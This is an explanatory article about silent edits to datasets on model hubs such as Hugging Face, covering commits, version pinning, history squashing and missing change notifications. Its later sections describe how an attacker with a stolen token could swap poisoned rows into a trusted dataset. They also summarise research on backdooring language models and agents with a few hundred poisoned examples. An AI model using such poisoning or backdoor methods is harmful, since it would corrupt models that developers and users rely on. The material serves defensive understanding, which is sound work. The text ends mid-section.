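# Changing datasets on model hubs: silent edits, version pinning and code that runs on loading

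## What is a dataset repository, and what does its name point to?

A model hub is a website that hosts machine-learning models and datasets for download. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, which holds much of the openly shared data used to train AI models. People usually load a dataset by writing one line of Python with its name, and a library fetches whatever the hub holds under that name. The dataset's owner can edit it at any time, so the same line can return different rows in March and June, and the person training on the data may never notice.

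Hugging Face says it hosts over three million models, one million datasets and two million small web apps. AI World reported that the number of datasets passed one million in May 2026 (*Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform*, 2026), and by mid-June Hugging Face's *Datasets* page showed 1,059,710. In July 2024, Zhao, Hou and colleagues had counted 174,226 (*Models Are Codes*, 2024). They called Hugging Face the largest hub overall, though Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, then listed about twice as many datasets and hardly any models. Popular datasets change too. In June 2026, GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems from OpenAI, had about 901,000 recent downloads, and its repository had last changed on 23 March.

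### Files, commits and hashes

A dataset repository is the versioned folder on a hub that holds one dataset. Its name combines the owner's account and the dataset's own name, as in `openai/gsm8k`. It contains the data files, usually in a common format such as CSV, JSON or Parquet (a table format that holds data without any program to run), and a file called `README.md`. Hugging Face's *Build and load* describes this file as the dataset card, which has a header of machine-readable settings followed by documentation for human readers. The settings can determine which file supplies the training rows and which supplies the test rows, so an owner can change what users receive by editing only the card.

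The versioning comes from Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes to source code. When an owner saves a set of changes, Git makes a commit, which is a saved state of the whole repository. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains the full directory of files, the identifier of the commit before it (its parent), the names of the people who made it, the times and a message. Git uses all of this to compute the commit's identifier, a 40-character string called the commit hash.

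A hash function turns content of any length into a short string. The same content always gives the same string, and for practical purposes different content gives a different one, however small the difference. In an example from the Git manual, the hash of a file that contains only the words "version 1" begins `83baae61`. When the 1 is changed to a 2, the hash begins `1f7a7a47`.

Now suppose that an account named `acme` publishes 1,000 film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative", as `acme/reviews`. The repository has two files, `README.md` and `train.csv`, and the owner has saved it three times. (The hashes are invented, and the table gives only their first seven characters.)

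| Commit | Parent | What the owner did | Where `main` points afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a41c07e` | none | uploaded both files | `a41c07e` |
| `5e92bd3` | `a41c07e` | corrected a sentence in `README.md`, then added the tag `v1.0` | `5e92bd3` |
| `7d1f0a9` | `5e92bd3` | changed the label of row 412 from "negative" to "positive" | `7d1f0a9` |

The edit to row 412 gives `train.csv` a new hash. The directory listing contains that hash, and the commit contains the listing's hash, so the edit also produces a new listing hash and a new commit hash. `README.md` keeps its hash. Commit `5e92bd3` is unchanged because Git never alters an existing commit, and anyone who has its hash can retrieve the reviews with the old label, as long as nobody has deleted the commit. Each commit also contains its parent's hash, so an owner who rewrote the first upload would have to replace the two later commits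 as well, and both replacements would have new hashes.

The name `main` did move, because it is a branch, a name that moves to each new commit. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* calls a branch a "lightweight movable pointer" and gives its size as 41 bytes, forty for a commit hash and one for the end of the line. A tag also names one commit, but it stays put when new commits arrive, so `v1.0` still points to `5e92bd3`. This is only a convention, and the owner can move a tag to another commit or delete it. Branches and tags are both mutable references, which means that what they point to can change while the name stays the same, as can't happen with a commit hash. In Hugging Face's tools, a "revision" is whichever branch, tag or commit hash a user asks for.

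Commits with the same hash contain the same files, but a new commit hash doesn't always mean that the data changed. For example, no reviews changed between the first and second commits of `acme/reviews`. Duplicating a repository with the Hub's button also gives the same files a new commit hash, because, as Hugging Face's *Next Steps* explains, the duplicated dataset starts with its whole history squashed into a single commit. To find out whether the data changed, one has to compare the hashes of the data files.

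### Where the large files are

Git suits source code, which is small, but dataset and model files commonly run to gigabytes, and Hugging Face's *Xet* mentions a few that reach terabytes. A full Git copy of a repository also includes every past version of every file, which would be impractical at this scale. The Hub therefore keeps only a small pointer file in the repository for each large file and stores the data separately.

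GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* shows a three-line example of such a pointer. The first line gives the version of the format. The second, `oid sha256:4cac1962…`, is a 64-character checksum of the real file, and the third, `size 84977953`, is that file's length in bytes, about 85 megabytes. The Hub first used Git Large File Storage, or Git LFS, but in August 2024 Hugging Face bought a startup, XetHub, to replace it. The new pointers keep the checksum and the size, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, and add a second hash for finding the file in the new storage. When an owner edits a file, the new system uploads only the parts that changed, so revising a few rows of a very large dataset now requires little uploading.

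The pointer contains a checksum of the large file, so changing one row in a 50-gigabyte file changes the checksum, the pointer and then the commit hash. A commit hash therefore identifies large files as reliably as small ones, but the large files can be retrieved only if their data are still in storage.

The Hub also offers Storage Buckets, which keep no version history. Hugging Face's loading function accepts a bucket's address in place of a repository's name, but a user who loads data this way can't specify a commit hash because buckets have no commits.

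### From the name to the rows

Most people meet this machinery through `datasets`, Hugging Face's Python library, and its function `load_dataset`. The general form of the call is `load_dataset("org/name")`. For the toy repository it looks like this:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset

ds = load_dataset("acme/reviews")
```

The steps below combine Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, which documents version 4.8.4 of the `datasets` library, and *Hub Local Cache*, which describes the downloaded files. A newer version, *datasets 5.2.0*, came out on 9 November 2026.

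1. The name resolves to a branch. The call contains no revision, so the library takes `main`.
2. The branch resolves to a commit. At the moment `main` points to `7d1f0a9…`, and the library writes that hash into a small text file, `refs/main`, in a cache folder on the user's disk.
3. The library works out how to read the files. It finds the most common data format in the repository, picks the matching reader, and sorts the files into splits such as "train" and "test" by their names or by the settings in the dataset card. (Older versions could instead run a loading script, a Python file from the repository itself.)
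4. The library downloads the files that the cache lacks. Each file goes once into a folder called `blobs`, with its own hash as its file name. A second folder, `snapshots`, has one subfolder per commit, whose entries link to the right blobs.
5. The library converts the data to Arrow, a table format that programs can read straight from disk, and returns the table to the user's program. The converted copy goes into a second cache, which Hugging Face's *Cache management* distinguishes from the cache of downloaded files.

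A user can also stream a dataset. The library then fetches rows over the network as the program reads them, and stores nothing. This is convenient when the dataset is too big for the disk, but it leaves no local copy to compare with later.

Suppose someone runs the two lines of Python after the second commit and again after the third. The first run loads `5e92bd3` and the second loads `7d1f0a9`, so one training example now has the opposite label even though the code is identical. The user's disk now has two snapshot folders, which show that the dataset changed, but few people would think to look there. The cache can also supply an old copy after the owner has published a new one, as a user reported in the forum thread *How exactly does datasets versioning work?*.

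`load_dataset` compares the number of splits, the number of rows in each and the list of downloaded files with what it expects. It can also compare the files' SHA-256 checksums, but this is off by default. If something fails to match, the user gets an error, and Hugging Face gives an edit by the dataset's author as the likely cause. The edit to row 412 didn't change any counts or file names, so the default checks don't detect it.

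The same call with a commit hash looks like this:

```python
ds = load_dataset(
    "acme/reviews",
    revision="5e92bd308f61ac794d20b7e3f5186c0a9e47d12b",
)
```

This is called pinning, which means requesting a fixed commit hash instead of a mutable reference. The first two steps are unnecessary because a 40-character hash already identifies a commit. Row 412 comes back as "negative", whatever the owner has since done to `main`. Requesting `revision="v1.0"` would return the same rows today, but only as long as the owner doesn't change the tag. Requesting `revision="main"` is the same as omitting the revision. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* introduces the setting with sample code that uses `revision="main"`, though a comment beside it says that a tag or a commit hash also works. Copying the sample unchanged therefore doesn't pin the dataset.

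### Altered data and hostile code

An attacker who controls what a dataset's name points to can do two quite different kinds of harm.

Data poisoning means changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might change the label to "positive" on every review that mentions a certain film studio, so that a model trained on the reviews rates that studio's films too highly.

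Remote code execution means that an outsider's code runs on someone's machine. This can happen when software loads a repository from a hub and also runs a program that the owner or an intruder in the owner's account put there.

Poisoned data harms the model trained on it and the people who rely on that model, not the computer that stores it. The harm begins when someone trains on the data, and may occur months later and far from the machine that downloaded it. Poisoning is also hard to recognise, because the commit that edited row 412 would look the same whether the edit was an attack or an honest correction.

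Hostile code in a dataset repository can act as soon as the dataset loads, without any training. It harms whoever operates the machine, though a model they train afterwards may be sound. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, studied the equivalent problem for models, where a setting called `trust_remote_code` lets a user allow code from a hub repository to run. They point out that such code has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. It can log keystrokes, copy files out, or open a connection through which the attacker types commands.

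The two harms need different defences. Loading a dataset on an isolated machine with no passwords on it limits what hostile code can reach, but it doesn't keep poisoned labels out of the model. Reading the rows carefully might reveal the labels, but by then any program that runs on loading has already run. One harm can also lead to the other, since code running on a trainer's machine can alter the training data there. The word "poisoning" can refer to either harm. Zhao and colleagues, for example, call their subject "malicious code poisoning", but they looked for planted programs, not altered training data.

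## How can a hosted dataset change after people have begun to use it?

One reason owners edit a dataset that people already use is to correct mistakes. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Maintaining MTEB* how they run a large benchmark for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Most of its datasets come from Hugging Face, and the maintainers switch to a new revision of a dataset when they learn of mislabelled or duplicate examples. Some dataset makers plan for corrections. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems from wireless communications, has numbered releases in which a correction raises the last digit and a new round of annotation raises the middle one. Its maintainers list the errors in a changelog and, from version 1.1 on, tag each release on the Hub.

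An owner may also have to remove somebody's photograph or a copyrighted text. Jasper Research, which maintains the image dataset *MONET* (2026), keeps old versions available as Hub revisions so that others can repeat their experiments, but it applies corrections and takedowns only to the newest version. An item removed on request can therefore be missing from `main` but still available to anyone with an old commit hash. To remove it completely, an owner has to delete part of the repository's history, and everyone who relied on the old commit then loses access to that commit.

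Owners also edit datasets to change the file format or cut storage costs. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* recommends fewer than 100,000 files per repository and suggests merging small files or exporting them to Parquet. Converting the data gives every data file a new hash even if all the rows are the same, so users have to compare the rows to tell whether the examples changed. Extra public storage starts at $12 per terabyte per month, which gives the owner of a large dataset a reason to delete old versions.

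### New commits and replaced files

A hosted dataset usually changes because its owner uploads or edits a file. If the repository is public, anyone can open the old commit in its history and compare it with the new one. The owner has to give the commit a title but doesn't have to explain the change any further, and the title can be as vague as "Update data".

If the new file has the same name as the old one, people's code keeps working unchanged. In one model repository on Hugging Face, a contributor added a file of model weights, `model.safetensors`, in November 2022. A commit of 28 April 2024 replaced it with a file of the same name and exactly the same size, 440,449,768 bytes, but the checksum in the pointer file differed. The commit's title, "Update LayerNorm tensor names to weight and bias", suggests a harmless renaming. Anyone with a file's checksum can search the repository's log for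 the commits that added or removed that version, as long as the history is intact.

Outsiders can also propose changes through a pull request, a set of commits they ask the owner to accept. Contributors on GitHub usually work in a separate copy of the repository, but on the Hub, as Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains, they push the commits to a special reference inside the original. The proposal doesn't change `main` until someone with write access merges it. A merged pull request leaves a fuller record than a direct commit because it has its own page with the contributor's name and any discussion.

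### Renaming, hiding and deleting a dataset

An owner can also restrict or remove access to a dataset. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* has one-line commands for renaming a repository, moving it to an organisation, making it private and deleting it. Deletion is irreversible. A private repository keeps its history, but only the owner or members of the owner's organisation can see it. An owner can also "gate" a repository, so that users must share their username and email address before they can download the files.

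*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) gives a rough indication of how often names change. It describes an attempt to copy 63,182 model repositories from the Hub on 15 and 16 August 2022, which failed for 186 of them, or 0.3%. The paper attributes the failures to owners changing the names in the meantime, but this is a guess, since a deletion would also make a copy fail.

Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings from volunteers, is an example of a dataset whose repository was emptied. Since October 2025 the Mozilla Foundation has distributed it only through its own site, Mozilla Data Collective, where users need an account and must accept new terms. The foundation's old repository *common_voice_13_0* still exists, but its current version has a notice about the move and no data. It still had 2,066 downloads in a month, presumably in part from programs that still requested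 the old name. This kind of change is at least hard to miss, because a program that tries to load the recordings will probably stop when it finds none.

### Deleting large files and rewriting history

All the changes described so far leave the old commits intact, unless the owner deletes the whole repository. Owners can also remove parts of the commit history, and Hugging Face documents several ways to do it.

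The narrowest way to remove data is to delete a single large file from storage through the repository's settings page. The commits that contained the file keep their hashes, and the pointer to it remains, with the file's checksum and length, but the file itself is gone. Anyone who tries to check out such a commit gets an error, unless they have told Git to ignore failed downloads. Deleting only the pointer removes the file from the newest version but leaves its data in storage. An owner who removes a sensitive file this way hides it only from people who load `main`.

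A more drastic method is the "super-squash", which compresses a branch's entire history into one commit. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* recommends it for owners whose hundreds of commits would clutter the history, and warns that nobody can retrieve the old history afterwards. The squash also removes the old versions of large files.

Suppose the owner of `acme/reviews` deletes the tag `v1.0` and squashes `main`. The Hub now lists a single commit, say `c90b6e4`, with the same files as `7d1f0a9`. The label in row 412 is therefore "positive", and nothing in the repository shows that it was ever "negative". Anyone who requests `5e92bd3` or `7d1f0a9` should get an error, even though the data in `7d1f0a9` were identical to those in the new commit. People who downloaded the old snapshots still have their local copies.

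The squash can leave a trace. After a Hugging Face employee squashed a small test repository, meganariley's *test-squash*, its page listed one commit titled "Super-squash branch 'main' using huggingface_hub", and every file had that commit's date. But the owner can choose another title, such as "Initial upload", which would make the dataset look new. The creation date might show that the dataset is older, because the Hub records it separately from the commits. However, Hugging Face began storing creation dates on 2 March 2022, so every repository created before then has that day as its creation date.

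Squashing can also leave behind files the owner meant to remove. Files that were on `main` when someone opened a pull request remain in the pull request's history, even if the contributor never touched them. Hugging Face therefore lets owners delete the reference behind a closed or merged pull request, again irreversibly. An owner who squashes a dataset to remove private data but forgets this step may leave the data where others can fetch them.

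The purpose of the squashing tool seems to have shifted. In a forum thread, *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a user complained that deleted files kept adding to the storage bill. A reply, apparently from Hugging Face staff, described squashing as a way for advanced users to reduce the number of commits, not to delete data. Hugging Face now recommends it for reclaiming space from old versions of large files. Owners can get the same result without the tool. A reply in another thread, *Impossible to delete lfs files*, advises an owner to copy only the latest commit, remove the unwanted files and force-push the result, which overwrites the history on the Hub.

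### Who hears about a change

By default, Hugging Face doesn't notify a dataset's users when its owner edits it. *Notifications* lists the events that trigger an email or a message on the website, and these include mentions, comments, discussions and pull requests, but not direct commits. Users also can't watch a single dataset. They can only watch its owner, and they are then notified of discussions in all of that owner's repositories.

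Users can learn of new commits by setting up a webhook, an automatic message that the Hub sends to a web address they choose. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains that users can register one for any repository, including other people's. The table compares the two systems.

| Change | Default notice to people who watch the owner | Webhook event |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commit, including a replaced file | none listed | content update |
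| Pull request | yes | discussion event, plus a content update for the new commits |
| Rename | none listed | move |
| Switch to private | none listed | settings update |
| Deletion of the repository | none listed | delete |
| Squashed history | none listed | presumably a content update, since `main` gets a new hash |

For a content update, the message contains the old and new commit hashes of every branch or tag that moved. A user who saves these messages has a record that the owner can't squash. But the record contains only hashes, so it doesn't preserve the old rows or show whether an edit changed a label or corrected a spelling in the dataset card. The user also needs a server that accepts the messages, which is a lot to set up for one training run.

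### When the data may not be what changed

Users tend to notice a change when their code fails or a page looks different, but neither is good evidence that somebody edited the data.

In 2022 a researcher asked on Hugging Face's forum, *Why do the commit histories of Hugging Face's datasets and models appear recent?* The researcher had examined several repositories the previous autumn, including GEM, a benchmark for text generation, but GEM's history now began on 25 January. Someone replied that people often improve a repository's metadata or documentation, and that GEM's latest commit only fixed a typo in the metadata. But an ordinary commit adds to a history without removing earlier commits, so a rewritten history or a fresh upload would explain the change better. The researcher asked whether such updates replace commit histories, and got no answer in the thread. Nothing in the thread suggests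 that GEM's examples changed, but the researcher could no longer show readers the history that the study had used.

In *Long-term reproducibility for `load_dataset`?*, another user reported that two lines of code for loading `sms_spam`, a collection of text messages, had stopped working. The code ran in a Docker image, which packages a program with fixed versions of all its libraries. It had worked about ten months earlier, but now failed with the message `KeyError: 'tags'`, although nothing in the image had changed. The user suspected an invisible change on Hugging Face's side and asked whether pinning the dataset would prevent this from happening again.

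The reply explained that the image contained an old version of `huggingface_hub`, the library that communicates with the Hub, which couldn't cope with recent changes to the site. The remedy was to upgrade the library. The user had frozen their own software, but it failed because the Hub had changed, with no sign that anyone had edited a text message. Hugging Face's later decision to stop running loading scripts broke other old code in a similar way.

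These failures waste people's time, but they rarely corrupt a result, because the program stops. By contrast, after the edit to row 412, the program runs normally but with different training data.

### Effects on scores and models

Dataset edits can make test results hard to compare. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, gives each test a version such as 3-A. According to its guide, *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, the number goes up when the dataset, scoring, prompt or time limit changes, and scores with different numbers may not be fairly comparable. A change in how users call the test affects only the letter, and old scores remain comparable.

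*Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known benchmark, had 3,000 difficult questions from subject experts when it came out. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, its makers settled on a final set of 2,500 on 3 April 2025. They had removed errors that the public reported through a bug bounty, and questions that were too easy to look up. To find the latter, they selected questions that a model answered correctly with search tools and incorrectly without them, then checked each one by hand. Models scored about the same on the shorter version. The makers announced the change and kept the old leaderboard under the name "HLE-preview". Later corrections go into a separate version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs reports that some harder questions have also replaced easy ones in that version.

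There seems to be no published case in which someone edited a hub dataset under its existing name and then measured the effect on a trained model. The closest is a 2023 experiment on the UltraFeedback dataset by Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software. UltraFeedback contains prompts, each with several AI responses and scores for their quality, and developers use it to train a model to prefer the better response. Argilla noticed that some responses had the top score of 10 despite a highly negative written critique, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

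While work on a fix continued, Argilla rebuilt the preferences by averaging other ratings in the same dataset, which covered helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. This changed the preferred response for about half of the prompts. Argilla then trained a model, Notus, with the recipe Hugging Face researchers had used for an earlier model, Zephyr, changing only the preference data.

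| Test | Zephyr (original scores) | Notus (rebuilt preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| GSM8K | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

These differences are small for a dataset with half its preferences changed, and some may be chance, since only one model was trained on each version. (The average also includes TruthfulQA, whose prompts had leaked into UltraFeedback.) They don't show that edits hardly matter, because Argilla replaced one reasonable measure of quality with another, a change that general tests of quality barely detect. An edit that affects a model's answers on one narrow subject, which is what a poisoner would want, might not show up in those tests at all. Argilla also published its version under a new name, `argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences`, so nobody who loaded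 the original received the new preferences without knowing it.

### How often repositories change

Researchers have collected commit histories in bulk to measure how models on the Hub change, but no comparably large study of datasets seems to exist.

Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, analysed more than 200,000 commits from about 50,000 models, which they sampled at random from the 380,000 on the Hub in November 2023. That is roughly four commits per model, including the first upload. Some models changed more often, and the researchers also drew a sample of 10,000 that each had at least ten commits. Only about 550 of the 380,000 models had tags that marked a release, and some of those tags only recorded a step in training. For nearly all models, then, a user who wanted a fixed version would have had to find a commit hash instead of a version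 name.

Many commits change only documentation, so a count of commits overstates how often the substance changes. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) looked at changes to weight files, which determine how a model behaves. Among 52,227 language models, 40.87% of these changes appeared neither in the version part of the model's name nor in its documentation. The kinds of change behind a "major" version didn't differ significantly from those behind a "minor" one, so version numbers weren't much help even where they existed.

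Changes made elsewhere can also reach the hosted copy late or not at all. Many developers write their code on GitHub and publish the finished model on the Hugging Face Hub, and no standard tool synchronizes the two. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the two sites for 904 models in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* and found that changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on the Hub. The developer of one Indonesian language model made repeated updates on GitHub in July and August 2020, but the Hub copy did not change until 22 September, when it received only some of them. The researchers matched activity by its timing and didn't trace individual changes, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on the real gap.

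These rates may not apply to datasets. A model developer may upload new weights after every training run, whereas many datasets are finished when they appear, and their owners may be more likely to fix the card than the rows. A proper count would have to compare the data files from one commit to the next, and then compare the rows to exclude edits that changed only the format. It would still miss some edits, because a dataset with a squashed history looks the same as one that nobody ever changed.

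## How could an attacker swap the data once a dataset has users?

An attacker can replace good rows in a hosted dataset with bad ones using the same commands an owner uses to correct errors. The attacker could be the owner or someone who has stolen the owner's credentials.

The attack starts with a clean dataset. People test and recommend it, and others copy its name into their training code. Later, an attacker with write access commits an altered data file under the same file name. Everyone who then loads the dataset from `main` gets the altered rows. The attacker can leave them there or restore the old file after a few days.

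The attacker may be the original owner, who could have planned the swap from the start, or a member of the organisation that owns the repository. An outsider could also make the swap after obtaining an access token, a string that programs use in place of a password. A stolen token is attractive because the dataset already has users, so the thief doesn't have to spend months building its reputation.

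Such tokens leak fairly often. In November 2023 the company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed Hugging Face tokens and found 1,681 that still worked. SecurityWeek reported that 655 users' tokens had write permission. They gave access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads, according to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*.

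Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords and keys, has since scanned the Hub's public datasets. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the datasets contained 787 working Hugging Face tokens, 237 of them with write access. Most had arrived with text scraped from elsewhere, but 63 were in repositories belonging to the tokens' owners. One person who exposed a write token was an administrator of several organisations that publish pretraining data. Hugging Face scans new uploads and emails the author when it finds a working secret, but it revokes its own tokens automatically only for enterprise customers.

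### Why earlier reviews give no protection

A review of a dataset covers only the commit that `main` points to on the day of the review, so its findings don't apply to the next commit. But the download count and the discussions belong to the repository, so they look just as reassuring after a swap as before it.

A short swap is especially easy to miss. Users get no notice by default, and the library's default checks don't detect an edit like the one to row 412. Once the attacker restores the old file, anyone who opens the dataset sees good rows, but models trained on the swapped data keep whatever they learned from it. The restored file has the same hash as the original, so a user who compares last month's file with today's finds no difference. Only the commits in between record the swap, and an attacker with enough access can squash them.

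The attack depends on nobody noticing the swap in time. A user who compares the swapped version with an earlier commit can find every changed row. If the attacker used a stolen token, the real owner may also notice an unfamiliar commit.

### Expired web addresses

The idea of changing a dataset's content after its makers have checked it comes from research on datasets that contain web links instead of the content itself. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets of this kind. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original websites. Publishers distribute links because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems.

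The makers of such a list see the images as they are when they collect the links. Someone who uses the list two years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap "split-view poisoning". It is possible because website owners only lease their domain names. If an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. The buyer can't change the captions or add links to the list.

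To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked which expired domains were for sale. They ranked those by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table shows seven of the ten datasets.

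| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
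| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links. With $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of COYO-700M or of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

These purchases help an attacker only if people still download the images, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. CC-3M, which was several years old, still had at least 29 downloads a month.

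They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions. A model trained on this copy put a chosen image in the attacker's category in 60% of tests. In another experiment of the same size, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as sexual content, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

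The paper also describes an attack on Wikipedia that resembles a short swap. AI developers usually train on official Wikipedia snapshots, which saved articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was saved, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if volunteers removed it from the live site an hour later. The researchers estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles, though they expected limits on rapid editing and account bans to keep the real figure lower. Similarly, restoring a hub dataset after three days doesn't correct the copies people have already downloaded.

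### Checksums and their cost

Carlini and colleagues propose that dataset makers publish a checksum of each image along with its link. The user's software recomputes the checksum after downloading the image and discards the image if the two checksums differ. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the makers are honest and computed the checksums before any attack.

Websites often change images for harmless reasons, such as to make them smaller, and a strict check rejects these images too. The researchers compared the original CC-3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched. A strict check would therefore have thrown away about 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A "perceptual" hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep many of these, but an attacker could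 design a poisoned image to pass it.

Checksums also don't help unless software verifies them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had checksums, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish image checksums. The researchers also added a checking option to `img2dataset`, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three link-based datasets from 2023, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still came out without checksums after the paper first appeared.

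### How a hub repository differs

Most hub repositories contain the data itself, so an attacker can't take over part of a dataset by buying an expired domain. But one account controls all of the data, whereas control of a dataset distributed as a list of links is split among thousands of website owners.

| | List of web links | Hub repository that holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the data | each website's owner, for that site's images | the owner and anyone else with write access |
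| How much one attacker can change | a small share, depending on the budget | every row |
| What the attacker can change | images, but not captions | data, labels and settings |
| Checksums | only if the makers add them | part of every commit |
| After a harmless change | the old image may be gone | the old version normally remains available |

A hub therefore avoids the serious drawback that checksums had for CC-3M. If an owner compresses the images in a repository, users can still load the earlier commit and get the originals.

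The checksum defence depends on an honest maintainer, but in a hub swap the attacker controls the maintainer's account. The new commit has a correct checksum for the poisoned file, so verifying it confirms only that the download is complete. A user can detect the swap only by comparing the new checksum or commit hash with one from before the swap. To address the danger of a compromised maintainer, Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of what maintainers distribute, similar to the logs that record website certificates. A repository's commit history partly serves as such a log, but its owner can rewrite it.

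Copying also affects how far a swap could spread. Ayrey found that 44% of the working secrets in the Hub's datasets appeared in more than one dataset. The most widespread, a key that someone had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, had reached 1,131 datasets. Poisoned rows could spread in the same way, and they would remain in the copies after the original owner removed them. Copies made before the swap would stay clean.

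### How many bad rows are enough?

An attacker who can change every row has good reason to change only a few, since a large change is easier to notice and may make the model visibly worse. Most of the relevant research concerns backdoored models, which behave normally unless their input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of poisoned documents an attack needs changes with model size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which gibberish followed a trigger, with the aim of making the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

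The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was scarcely weaker against them. Researchers had previously usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

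Many users of hub datasets fine-tune models, which means they train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also mention an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative, similar to the attack on a film studio's reviews imagined earlier.

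Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent, a system that carries out actions such as running commands. Their backdoor added a hidden, harmful action. Across 161 training runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. It became common only from about 1,000. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Near the threshold, the result depended partly on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

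Clean rows can also make poison more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In their main experiment, a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

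They attribute this to the contrast that the ordinary lists provide. If every example mentions Michael, training gives the model no basis for connecting his name with anything in particular. Once most examples lack both the name and the hidden trait, the name helps predict the trait. Someone who tested suspicious rows by training a model on them alone could therefore conclude that they were harmless. In a large hub dataset with a few bad rows, the other rows would supply the contrast.

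The results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. The version with number lists also works only if the attacker's and victim's models start from the same base model, but Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without this requirement. They fine-tuned a model on 600 examples with outdated bird names as answers, and it rarely wrote like someone from the nineteenth century. After they added 20,000 examples with current bird names, it wrote that way in 71.9% of its answers to prompts with the trigger.

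### From pretraining to finished models

The figure of 250 documents calls for caution because Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, mostly gibberish and switching languages. They also measured the pretraining backdoors in models that had not gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They report that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

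Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more ambitious backdoor, with a trigger meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the attacker's command.

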